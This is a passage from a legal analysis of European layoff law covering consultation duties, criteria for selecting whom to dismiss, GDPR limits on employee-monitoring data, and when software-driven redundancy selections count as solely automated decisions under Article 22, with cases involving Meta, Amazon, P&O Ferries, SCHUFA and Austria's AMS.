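Other companies did consult, and found it slow. *Tech Companies Struggle To Lay Off European Workers* (Ascott, 2023) summarises a Bloomberg report that Google and Amazon were having difficulty cutting jobs in Europe because they had to negotiate with elected representatives. According to Bloomberg, Google was trying to persuade people in France and Germany to leave voluntarily in return for severance, while Amazon offered some senior managers in France up to a year's pay.

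Works councils in Germany and France cannot veto redundancies. A German employer with more than 20 staff must try to agree with its council on whether and how to make a large cut, and the council can insist on a social plan that sets severance. In France, a company with at least 50 employees that plans ten or more redundancies within 30 days must draw up a job-protection plan, consult its staff committee for up to two, three or four months depending on the number of redundancies, and get the labour authority's approval. The representatives' bargaining power comes mainly from the time this takes. If a company wants to cut 90 French engineers who earn €8,000 a month, two months of talks cost it about €1.4 million in salaries, so it may prefer to pay people to leave sooner.

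Requiring consultation first probably raises the cost of a layoff more reliably than it saves jobs. Still, an engineer who chooses to leave with a year's pay is much better off than one who is locked out of her account overnight.

### An agreed layoff in Barcelona

Layoffs can still be challenged in court after consultation ends in agreement. Telus International, a Canadian contractor, moderated content for Meta in Barcelona through a local company, CCC Barcelona Digital Services. After Meta ended the contract, Telus cut 2,062 jobs in 2025 under a package it had agreed with the main unions. A minority union, FIST, sued Meta and Telus and asked a Barcelona court on 15 September 2026 to declare the redundancies null and order Telus to rehire the staff, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

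FIST bases its case on retaliation rather than a lack of consultation. It claims that the layoffs were retaliatory because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in. Others had sued over the psychological effects of watching violent material. FIST also disputes the economic grounds, since Telus still provides services elsewhere in Europe. Lawyers for the two companies told the court that the loss of Meta's contract was sufficient grounds for the layoffs. The judges gave no date for a decision.

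The majority unions' signature will probably count against FIST on the economic grounds, because Spanish courts tend to give such agreements some weight. It matters less to the retaliation claim, since a union cannot sign away an individual's right to sue without being punished for it. The claim against Meta is harder because Article 2(4) of the directive covers decisions by a company that controls the employer, and a customer that cancels a contract does not ordinarily control its supplier. This is why FIST alleges a "corporate network" and Meta's lawyer, according to The Straits Times, called the relationship "purely commercial".

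### What skipping consultation costs

The directive requires countries to enforce these duties but leaves them to choose how, and national laws differ a great deal. *Sewel* repeats that enforcement measures must provide effective judicial protection and really deter employers.

| Country | Redundancies that trigger the duty | If the employer dismisses people without consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Within 30 days: more than 5 (21–59 staff); 10% or more than 25 (60–499); 30 (500 or more) | Dismissals are void; contracts and wages continue until the employer starts again |
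| France | 10 within 30 days, in a company with at least 50 staff | Dismissals without an approved plan are void; reinstatement, or at least six months' pay |
| Spain | Within 90 days: 10 (under 100 staff), 10% (100–299) or 30 (300 or more) | Dismissals are null; reinstatement with back pay |
| Ireland | Within 30 days: 5 (21–49 staff), 10 (50–99), 10% (100–299) or 30 (300 or more) | Dismissals stand; up to four weeks' pay each, and possible fines |
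| UK | 20 at one establishment within 90 days | Dismissals stand; up to 180 days' pay each |

In Germany, even a void dismissal becomes final if the employee misses the three-week deadline for suing, and an employee who wins may still lose the job. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's trading-company case, the employee won after more than five years, but a second dismissal had meanwhile ended his job on 31 July 2021, four months later than the first would have. Employees benefit most from a dismissal being void when the company is still in business and wants to end the dispute.

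Irish compensation is low. If Twitter had consulted nobody, the maximum for 140 people would have been 560 weeks' pay, roughly the cost of employing 11 of them for a year. An employer that dismisses people before the 30 days are over can also face a criminal fine of up to €250,000, a small sum for a company Musk had just bought for $44 billion.

In the UK, a tribunal can make a "protective award" against an employer that failed to consult, with the amount based on how serious the failure was. Employees need not show any loss. The maximum was 90 days' pay until 6 April 2026, when the Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled it to 180.

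The P&O Ferries dismissals showed that an employer could skip consultation and pay roughly the old maximum award instead. On 17 March 2022 the company dismissed 786 seafarers without consulting their unions, and told many of them in a short recorded video. A week later its chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told MPs there was "absolutely no doubt" that the law had required consultation. P&O had chosen not to consult because it believed no union would accept its plan to replace the crews with agency workers at an average of about £5.50 an hour. It offered the seafarers severance that included up to 13 weeks' pay for the missing consultation, almost exactly the 90 days' pay a tribunal could have awarded. Nearly all accepted and gave up their claims. The packages cost about £36.5 million in total.

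Criminal law did not prevent the dismissals either. Failing to notify the British government of large redundancies is an offence, but employers of ships' crews must instead notify the country where the ship is registered. EUR-Lex's *Collective redundancies* describes the same rule in the EU directive. P&O's ships were registered in Cyprus, the Bahamas and Bermuda, and the company notified those countries on the day of the dismissals. In August 2022 the Insolvency Service, which investigates such cases, decided not to prosecute.

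Doubling the award might not have changed the outcome. For a seafarer on £36,000 a year, another 13 weeks' pay comes to £9,000, or about £7 million for all 786. A company that expects to save more than that on wages every year can still afford to pay it. In Germany or Spain, the seafarers could have gone to court to keep their contracts, and P&O would have owed their wages as well as those of the agency crews. P&O could still have offered them money to leave, but the law would not have set the amount in advance.

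## Which data and criteria may be used to choose who goes

A German employer that cuts one of several similar jobs must normally dismiss the person who would suffer least from losing the job, even if that person is its best performer. A French employer must weigh family responsibilities and length of service as well as the quality of the work. British and Irish employers may rank people mainly by performance if they do it fairly. In all four countries, a ranking that penalises people for pregnancy, illness or part-time work can be discriminatory. Employers in all four also need a lawful basis for using the data behind the ranking, which matters a lot in technology companies because their systems log much of what staff do.

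### Social criteria in Germany and France

Under section 1(3) of Germany's Employment Protection Act, an employer that dismisses people for business reasons must consider their length of service, age, the people they support and any severe disability. German lawyers call this social selection. The employer compares people in the same establishment who work at the same level and could take over each other's jobs. For example, it would compare one payments engineer with another, but not with a recruiter or her own manager. The Act sets no weights for the criteria, and many employers use a points table.

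Suppose a company in Munich has to cut one of four interchangeable engineers. It gives each engineer one point per year of age, one per year of service, four per dependant and five for a severe disability. Its software also counts the code changes each engineer completed in the past 12 months. One of the engineers, Lena, spent six of those months on parental leave and has since returned.

| Engineer | Age | Years of service | Dependants | Severe disability | Social points | Code changes in 12 months | Changes per month worked |
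|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrin | 52 | 17 | 1 | No | 73 | 61 | 5.1 |
| Murat | 41 | 9 | 2 | Yes | 63 | 70 | 5.8 |
| Lena | 36 | 7 | 1 | No | 47 | 48 | 8.0 |
| Jonas | 29 | 3 | 0 | No | 32 | 92 | 7.7 |

If the company ranks the four by yearly count, it dismisses Lena. If it adjusts the count for her leave, she becomes the most productive of the four, and it dismisses Katrin instead. Under social selection, Jonas has the fewest points, so the company must dismiss him even though he completed the most changes.

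The company can try to keep Jonas. The Act lets an employer leave people out of the selection if their knowledge, skills or performance give it a legitimate interest in keeping them. But the employer has to show what it would lose, and German courts weigh that loss against the situation of the colleague who would be dismissed instead, here Lena. A high count of code changes would probably not justify keeping him, but being the only person who understands the billing system might.

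A dismissed engineer can ask the employer to explain its selection, and she wins her case if a correct selection would have spared her. She is less likely to win if the company agreed the points table with its works council, because a court then checks the weights only for gross errors. The court also checks only for gross errors if the company and works council agreed on a list of employees to dismiss.

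French law includes performance among the criteria. Article L. 1233-5 of the Labour Code lists family responsibilities, especially those of single parents; length of service; characteristics such as disability or age that make it hard to find new work; and professional quality. Unless a collective agreement sets the criteria, the employer does so after consulting the staff committee. The employer may give one criterion extra weight but must take all of them into account, even for a single redundancy.

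Suppose the same four people worked in Lyon. Their employer gives one point per year of service, four per dependant, ten to anyone disabled or over 50, and up to 30 for professional quality, in proportion to the number of code changes. Katrin and Murat keep their jobs, with about 50 points each. Jonas has 33 and Lena 27, so the employer dismisses Lena. If the employer instead counts changes per month worked, Lena's parental leave no longer lowers her score. She then has 41 points and Jonas 32, so the employer dismisses Jonas.

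A French employer that gets the order of dismissals wrong usually has to pay damages for the harm, but the error alone doesn't make the dismissal unfair. In Germany, an employee dismissed because of the same kind of error can keep her job.

### More freedom elsewhere

Dutch employers have very little discretion. They sort interchangeable staff into five age bands, spread the cuts proportionally across the bands, and dismiss the most recently hired in each band first. Performance does not count, apart from narrow exceptions. Under Italy's law on collective dismissals, employers consider family responsibilities, length of service and business needs in combination, unless they agree on other criteria with the unions.

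Spanish employers may largely choose their own criteria but must be able to defend them. In September 2025, a Castilla y León court accepted that a translation company had grounds for a redundancy because it was losing money as clients turned to machine translation. The Spanish law firm Garrigues concludes from the ruling that, among other requirements, an employer making an AI-related redundancy must choose the affected worker by objective, reasonable and provable criteria. Garrigues also considers that replacing someone with a machine simply to save money would not be a sufficient reason for dismissal.

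In the UK and Ireland, employers commonly score a pool of staff on skills, performance, disciplinary record and sometimes length of service. British tribunals still rely on *Williams v Compair Maxam* (1982), under which criteria should not depend solely on the opinion of the person choosing, and someone else should be able to check them against records. A count of code changes is easy to check, but a fair procedure also lets an engineer argue, before the decision, that the count is a poor measure of her work. Tribunals ask whether the employer acted reasonably and do not normally rescore staff themselves.

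Neither country's law requires the company to spare the person with the most dependants. In London, Jonas would probably be the safest of the four.

### Leave, illness and part-time work

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, such as dismissing an engineer because she is pregnant. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. British equality law has a similar test.

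Ranking employees by yearly output is a rule of this kind. Women take most of the long parental leave in Europe, so a count that doesn't adjust for leave will usually lower women's scores more often than men's. The company has a legitimate interest in keeping productive people, but it could measure output per month worked, which makes it hard to argue that the yearly count is necessary. The same reasoning applies to an engineer on a three-day week who completes three fifths of a full-time colleague's work. EU law also protects part-time workers directly, whatever their sex.

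The Court of Justice considered a very similar situation in *Riežniece* (2013). A Latvian ministry was abolishing posts and had assessed one of its officials while she was on parental leave. The court held that the employer must apply exactly the same criteria to people on leave as to those at work, and that the criteria must not depend on physical presence. An assessment based on last year's logins or messages would not meet this requirement for anyone who spent the year on leave.

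Employers can also go too far in protecting employees on maternity leave. In *Eversheds v De Belin* (2011), a British law firm had to choose between two property lawyers, one of whom was on maternity leave. One criterion was how quickly clients paid, and the firm gave the lawyer on leave the maximum score because she had no current files. Her male colleague lost his job by half a point and won a sex discrimination claim. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said the firm could have measured both lawyers at the last date when both were working.

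Absence through illness is a harder case because employers can reasonably worry about it. Spain once allowed dismissal for repeated short absences, even with a doctor's note. In *Ruiz Conejero* (2018), the Court of Justice held that such a rule may discriminate against disabled people, who are likely to be absent more often, unless it goes no further than necessary to combat absenteeism. Spain repealed the provision in 2020. A score that falls with every sick day could discriminate in the same way, even if nobody decided to count absences.

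Some employees have stronger protection. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2018 that an employer in the EU may include a pregnant woman in a collective redundancy, in a case where the Spanish bank Bankia had relied on an employee's low assessment score. The employer must give her written reasons unconnected with the pregnancy and tell her the objective criteria it used. In Germany, the employer also needs a public authority's approval before dismissing someone who is pregnant, on parental leave or severely disabled. This requirement would protect Murat in Munich even if his social points did not.

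### Legal basis, consent and purpose

A company that ranks its staff is using their personal data, so it needs a legal ground under the GDPR. German law provides one for age, length of service and dependants by obliging the employer to consider them. The GDPR gives information about disability extra protection but allows its use where employment law requires it. Ratings and activity logs are harder to justify. An employer will generally argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping its best people. It must then show that it needs the data for this and that the employees' interests do not outweigh its own.

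According to Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter*, Germany's Federal Administrative Court has confirmed that a company can rely on legitimate interests only if it properly told people what those interests are. A privacy notice that mentions only "service improvement" would therefore be a weak basis for using the data to choose whom to lay off.

Employers can rarely rely on staff consent, because it must be freely given and an employee who fears for her job is in no position to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, considers consent at work problematic for this reason. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time, and those with the lowest scores would presumably do so first.

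Purpose limitation is probably the strongest objection to using activity logs. A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way incompatible with them. If a company records when people connect to its network to detect intruders, and later ranks staff by their hours online, it has changed the purpose. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, it would have to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what employees could expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use may affect them and which safeguards exist. The link is weak and employees may lose their jobs, so the company would struggle to show that the new use is compatible. Using annual performance reviews is easier to defend, since employees already expect them to affect their careers.

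Regulators also object to employers collecting some data at all. Baker McKenzie reports that the Italian regulator issued a warning about a plug-in that used AI to gauge the mood of employees' workplace messages, and that the Spanish regulator fined a company €200,000 for making drivers install work apps on their own phones. The apps collected more data than the job needed.

These breaches do not automatically overturn a dismissal, because data-protection authorities cannot reverse one and courts can treat the data and the dismissal separately. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to consider keystroke records that an employer had secretly collected on a web developer without a concrete suspicion, and the dismissal failed for lack of evidence. But courts often admit footage from visible cameras in theft cases, as Spain's Supreme Court recently did. In a redundancy, an employer that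 has to defend its ranking but cannot use the data behind it has little left to show that the selection was fair.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners in France

In the most detailed European ruling on performance data, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million on 27 December 2023 (CNIL, *Employee monitoring*, 2024). Each warehouse worker carried a scanner that logged every item they stored, picked or packed. Amazon turned the scans into statistics on quality, productivity and inactivity, which it used to move people between tasks, plan shifts, train staff and assess them every week. Amazon told CNIL that it monitored 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

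CNIL criticised three indicators in particular. The "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when someone scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" flagged a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" covered interruptions of one to ten minutes. CNIL concluded that workers might have to justify every pause, and that none of the three indicators could rest on Amazon's legitimate interests. It also found that keeping all the data on everyone for 31 days broke the data-minimisation rule, which allows a company to use only the data its purpose requires. Weekly totals for each employee, for example, would have been enough to assess them.

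Amazon defended the system with the example of a sudden peak in orders, when it may have to move workers from shelving goods to packing them. After CNIL's findings, it nevertheless said it would switch off the speed alert and raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reported.

The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, partly sided with Amazon on 23 December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the speed alert was meant to catch storage mistakes and did not make anyone work faster or slower. The court also reasoned that idle time appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes and did not affect statutory breaks. PPC Land says the latency indicator applied only just before and after scheduled breaks. That is narrower than CNIL's description and helps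 to explain why the court found the intrusion acceptable.

The court upheld the finding on storage because Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days for any of its purposes, including performance assessment. It called this serious negligence but cut the fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Overview of the months of December 2025 and January* confirms. Amazon had not contested other breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly and to secure its video system adequately.

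French law does not forbid employers to measure individual work closely, and an indicator with a narrow purpose may be lawful even if employees dislike it. But the court was not asked whether the indicators could be grounds for dismissal, and it did not approve them for that use. Scanner activity is also a better measure of warehouse work than typing is of engineering. Ten minutes without a scan probably means that something has interrupted the work, while an engineer may go ten minutes without typing because she is reading code or thinking about it.

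The ruling on storage could matter more for layoffs, because a redundancy ranking normally looks back over a year or longer. The court did not set 31 days as a general limit, and an employer with a better explanation might keep some data longer. But if Amazon could not justify keeping a month of detailed scanner data for weekly assessments, a software company would find it hard to justify keeping a year of keystrokes in case it later cuts jobs. Quarterly or annual ratings would be much closer to the totals that CNIL recommended.

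### Works councils and selection software

German works councils cannot veto redundancies, but section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires their agreement before an employer introduces technical systems intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers most ticket trackers and chat programs. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

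Section 95 of the same Act also requires the council's agreement to guidelines on whom to dismiss, including a points table. Since 2021, the Act has expressly covered guidelines drawn up with AI, and the council may bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess an AI system. A council that learns of an unapproved ranking can ask a court to stop its use. If it acts too late, the dismissals are not void merely because it did not approve the ranking. These powers do not exist in an office without a council.

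French employers must consult staff committees about new technology and monitoring. The committees cannot refuse it, but they can delay it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's use of new AI tools because the company had started using them before the consultation was over.

The Court of Justice held on 19 December 2024, in case C-65/23, that a works agreement on employee data must comply with the GDPR as a whole, including its rules on necessity, and that judges must be able to review this fully. Employers therefore cannot treat such an agreement, a binding contract with the works council, as permission in itself under data-protection law, as some do. The employer in the case was testing a cloud-based HR system and had agreed with its council which data it could load. It also transferred data that the agreement did not cover, including salaries, home addresses and tax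 numbers, and an employee sued. Ogletree Deakins' *European Court Of Justice Ruling On Works Agreements* (2025), a note from a law firm that represents employers, stresses that the two sides cannot decide between themselves what is necessary. Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 in May 2025, an amount unlikely to deter employers.

A works agreement is therefore not enough, but an employer may still need one. CMS's *If a required works agreement is missing* (2026) describes an Austrian case about 360-degree feedback, in which several people around an employee assess them. The employer ran the feedback on a tool called MyHR, which its general works agreement on employee data did not cover. Austria's Data Protection Authority held that using the tool without the required agreement in itself breached the GDPR, and that the employer could not rely on legitimate interests instead.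 The authority banned the tool until an agreement was in place.

This helps employees, because they can complain to the authority free of charge without waiting for the council to act. The decision is final, but it comes from a first-instance regulator and no court has reviewed it. CMS hopes the Court of Justice will settle the point. If the Austrian reading also applies in Germany, where councils have similar powers, an unapproved ranking could lead to a GDPR fine as well as a dispute with the council.

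### The lawsuit against Meta

An American lawsuit against Meta illustrates how an employer might use monitoring data to choose whom to dismiss, although the court has not established that Meta did so. Twenty-six anonymous employees sued in California on 13 July 2026, according to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). They were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whose jobs Meta was cutting. All had taken protected leave and had requested or received adjustments for a disability. They had lost access to Meta's systems on 20 May but were still on the payroll (Carrier Management, 2026).

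The employees allege that Meta used keystroke and activity data, algorithm-assisted performance rankings, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI tools. *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (Wiessner, 2026) also describes a productivity score that the plaintiffs say came from scanning keystrokes, screens, emails and browser history. According to Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, one plaintiff says that her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system counted her absence as a gap instead of excluding it from the measurement period. Lena's case raises the same problem with code changes instead of AI usage. The lawsuit appears to be the first of its kind against a large American technology company, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*.

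Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions, and denies that it chose whom to dismiss based on AI usage. Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he thought the claims raised "serious questions" but that the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. He said they could not rebut Meta's account because they "were not in the rooms where it happened", so he felt bound to accept it.

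The plaintiffs had also signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration. In August Meta argued that they could seek everything they wanted there, and that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). On 24 August Orrick indicated that he would probably refuse the injunction. He suggested that the employees could ask the arbitrators for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026).

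The number of plaintiffs is weak evidence that the selection was skewed. If one in 40 Meta employees had recently taken such leave, a random cut of 8,000 would have included about 200 people who had. To show a skew, the plaintiffs would need to compare the dismissal rate of people who had taken leave with the rate for everyone else, and Meta holds those figures.

In Europe, the alleged conduct would be subject to several rules that California lacks. A Berlin employer that ranked engineers by activity would have skipped the social selection that German law requires. If it had a works council, it would also have needed the council's agreement to the software. Scanning everyone's keystrokes and screens would be very hard to defend under the GDPR, whether or not the scores affected the layoffs. Meta's main defence, that a human made the decisions, would not resolve any of these problems, although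 it matters under the separate rule on solely automated decisions.

An employee in Dublin would have less to rely on, since Irish law has no compulsory social criteria and no general works councils. She would still find it easier to start a case than the Californian plaintiffs did. An arbitration clause in her contract could not remove her right to bring an unfair dismissal claim, and in a collective redundancy the employer must give staff representatives its proposed selection criteria in writing.

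Under EU discrimination law, once an employee establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, where staff could not tell how the employer had set their individual pay supplements, the Court of Justice held that lower average pay for women was enough to shift the burden of proof. An opaque layoff score is closely comparable. A Dublin engineer who could show that people returning from leave had lost their jobs at twice the usual rate would probably shift the burden without having to show how the company made its choices.

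## When a layoff decision counts as solely automated

Meta's main defence in California is that people, not software, chose whom to dismiss. In the EU, that defence would answer a complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally forbids an employer to let software alone decide who loses their job. It would probably fail if the people had only approved a list that the software produced. The UK had the same rule as the EU until 5 February 2026. British employers may now let software decide in more cases, provided the employee can challenge the result.

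### The three conditions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract.

It is less clear whether a low performance score has a significant enough effect to fall under Article 22, because it may have no consequences for months. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, proposes that a judgement that lowers a person's standing and later chances would be significant enough, but missing one opportunity, such as a ride that an app gives to another driver, would not. A score that the employer stores and later uses to pick people for redundancy would be such a judgement, although Mike draws the distinction mainly from cases about platforms.

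The GDPR does not define "decision", but its explanatory introduction mentions software that evaluates "performance at work" and gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. Article 22 can apply to very simple programs. In 2019 the Finnish data protection ombudsman applied it to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically excluded credit applicants because of an age limit.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a narrower view in its draft guide *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guide does not count a system as automated decision-making (ADM) if it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An employer could argue that a spreadsheet applying a "last in, first out" rule is not ADM for the same reason. That is plausible for a rule that depends on one undisputed date, but much less plausible for a score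 that combines code changes, ratings and chat activity, because the program then evaluates the person.

The digital-rights network EDRi reads a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as confirming that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle". The proposed Digital Omnibus has not yet changed the article's text.

### Why the exceptions rarely fit a dismissal

Under Article 22's three exceptions, software may decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer's legitimate interests, the usual ground for ranking staff, are not an exception, as an article in Privacy Laws & Business (2025) points out.

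Consent is as unreliable here as it is for ranking staff. The French and German rules on choosing whom to lay off set out the factors an employer must consider, but they do not authorise a program to assess them.

The contract exception is more arguable. Its wording covers "entering into, or performance of" a contract, and a dismissal ends one. Section 31 of Germany's data-protection act regulates scores used to decide on the "establishment, implementation or termination" of a contract, which shows how easily a drafter could have included termination. The comparison proves little, though, because different legislatures wrote the two texts. An employer might reply that giving notice is a right under the contract and so part of performing it.

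Even if a court accepted that, the employer would have to show that automation was necessary. If it had to choose 200 people and a proper review of each case took half an hour, ten managers could finish the 100 hours of work in under two days. An employer that must consult for 30 days anyway would struggle to explain why it could not find that time. A company that handles millions of small transactions a day has a much better argument that it needs automation.

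Even an employer that met the contract or consent exception would have to offer the employee at least human intervention and a chance to give her view and contest the decision. In Germany, hearing the works council before a dismissal would not be enough, because the intervention must come from the employer.

Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This is a particular problem in Germany, where employers must consider severe disability when choosing whom to make redundant. A program that made the whole selection would have to use health data, so it would have to meet one of these conditions as well as an ordinary exception.

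### When a score is already the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, is the leading judgment on the argument that software only produced a score and a person made the decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data-protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she sued the authority, and the court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

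The CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges also worried that companies could get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision. SCHUFA would then owe no explanation because it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could give none because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

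The judgment does not discuss employees, but Aza (2024), in *Scores as Decisions?*, considers it significant for algorithmic decisions at work. It fits most closely where an employer buys its ranking from an outside supplier and follows it without understanding it. CIPL (2024), a privacy think tank, wants to limit the ruling to its facts, because a broad reading could lead to "untenable and inconsistent outcomes". That objection has some force if the employer built the ranking itself, because the company making the decision then also knows how the score works and can explain it.

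It probably gains little from this, however. With only one company involved, a court can ask whether a person there made the decision, and the answer again depends on how closely managers followed the score.

CMS's *Impact of the CJEU's Schufa judgment on the use of AI*, a law firm's article on HR software, notes that the court left open how closely decisions must follow a score before the score itself counts as the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score in SCHUFA counted as a decision because the banks were found to have almost always followed it. An employer that dismisses 195 of the 200 people with the lowest scores has a case much like SCHUFA's, while one that dismisses 120 of them does not. It is unclear where between those numbers the line falls. Even a high rate of agreement is not conclusive, since managers who carefully checked a good ranking would mostly agree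 with it, but the employer would then need other evidence that they had checked.

### The Austrian jobseekers' algorithm

In September 2025, the Austrian employment service, AMS, won a case about AMAS, a program it had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. AMAS used nine kinds of data, including age, gender, education, health and care responsibilities. It sorted people into high, medium and low groups, which affected the help they got. People in the low group could still use at least 90% of the available support measures, but not the expensive specialised training.

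Austria's Data Protection Authority banned the employment service's AMAS program in August 2020. A first appeal succeeded, but after SCHUFA a higher court overturned that ruling and ordered the case to be reconsidered. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban, holding that the service's advisers, not the program, made the assessments. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the victory came too late for the service, which had been forced to delete the data and had abandoned the project.

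PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the facts that persuaded the court. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before making their assessment. They could read an explanation of the program's result and ask a designated colleague to check it. They were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score in each case, and the program could not overwrite their corrections. Their training covered matters that AMAS ignored, such as debts, housing and motivation. The service also tracked their changes so it could step in if someone routinely accepted the scores. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, adds that advisers had to discuss the score with the jobseeker and record any disagreement.

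None of this existed in the loan case as the Wiesbaden court described it, where a low score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan and the lender could not see how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Data Protection Authority had argued, citing expert reports, that people tend to adopt a program's suggestions regardless of their instructions. The court answered that nothing indicated the advisers would do so, given the guidelines and controls. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because AMAS had only been through a pilot and there was little experience of how advisers would treat the score after years of heavy caseloads. The judges seem to have relied mainly on how the service had designed the process.

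According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Austria still restricts some automated scoring. In the same month, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating a consumer's score for use in automated decisions unless that consumer agreed.

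### A practical test of human involvement

The decisions and the regulators' guidance suggest four questions about a person who is supposed to have made a layoff decision. These are a summary rather than a legal test, and a reviewer who fails on one will often fail on the others.

The reviewer must have the authority to change the result. In 2019 the ICO added that reviewers need to be confident they will not suffer for changing it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A manager has less authority than her job title suggests if her director questions every departure from the ranking.

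CMS says the reviewer needs enough time to check the software's assessment and reach their own expert decision. The ICO considers that the review must also take place before the employer applies the decision, while someone can still change it. An appeal after the dismissal email may count as a safeguard, but it cannot make the original decision a human one.

A manager who reviews a software score before a layoff needs to know what the score measures and what it leaves out, and needs some information that the software did not use. A Portuguese university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and estimated the likelihood of fraud. It said that professors would decide what to do about the scores. In May 2021 the Portuguese data-protection authority rejected this argument because the professors had no guidance on interpreting a score and would therefore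 tend to confirm it. Similarly, a manager who sees only "48" next to the name of Lena, the Munich engineer whose parental leave lowered her yearly count of code changes, has no reason to question the number.

Mike cites the legal scholar Sarra's view that the employer has to prove a human intervened in the individual case, and that general monitoring of the system is not enough. The ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved, and rejects occasional spot checks because no human is involved in the decisions left unchecked. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in 2023 partly because the company could not show what its reviewers had done.

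Records of when managers departed from the software's score are especially useful evidence, but requiring a written justification only for disagreements can distort the decisions, because agreeing is less work. It would be better to require a short reason for every name.

Employers can show that a decision was not solely automated. In January 2021 the Spanish data-protection authority accepted that employees of the bank Caixabank used their own judgement when they made credit and pricing decisions with the help of customer profiles, so Article 22 did not apply. It still fined the bank €6 million for not telling customers enough about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent.

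### Three layoffs at one company

Suppose a company in an EU country has 2,000 engineers and wants to cut 200. Its software scores every engineer based on ratings and activity logs. The company could use these scores in at least three ways.

| | Software picks and sends | One manager approves the list | Managers rank their own teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The software selects the 200 lowest scores and emails them | A vice-president approves the 200 names in an hour | 40 managers each choose five of their 50 engineers |
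| Authority | Nobody reviews the list | She may remove names | They choose the names |
| Time | None | 18 seconds per name | A week |
| Information | None | Name, team and score | Score and its known gaps, reviews, project plans, a talk with each engineer |
| Record | The software's log | One click | A reason for each name; 62 of the 200 were not among the lowest scores |
| Solely automated? | Yes | Almost certainly | Probably not |

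If the software picks and sends, the executives who set the number of job cuts and chose what the score would measure have decided nothing about any particular engineer. The company will point to those choices, but the ICO does not count designing or building a system as human involvement, because it happens long before the system produces a decision about anyone. A German company would also need 200 signed letters, but an HR clerk who only signs the printed letters has not reviewed the selection.

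The vice-president has a stronger case if she strikes out three names because she knows those engineers keep the payment system running. This shows that she could change the list and that she decided about those three herself. It does little to show that she decided about the other 197 if she never considered them. If the software then adds the next three engineers from the bottom of the ranking to get back to 200, it has chosen them as well. The company's best answer would be that team leaders had already reviewed the names carefully, in which case it should have their notes.

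The 40 managers also used the score, and it may have influenced them a lot. Article 22 does not forbid that influence. The managers knew the score's gaps and had other information, and almost a third of their choices differed from the software's. If only four choices had differed, the company would have to rely on the managers' written reasons to show that they had not just copied the ranking.

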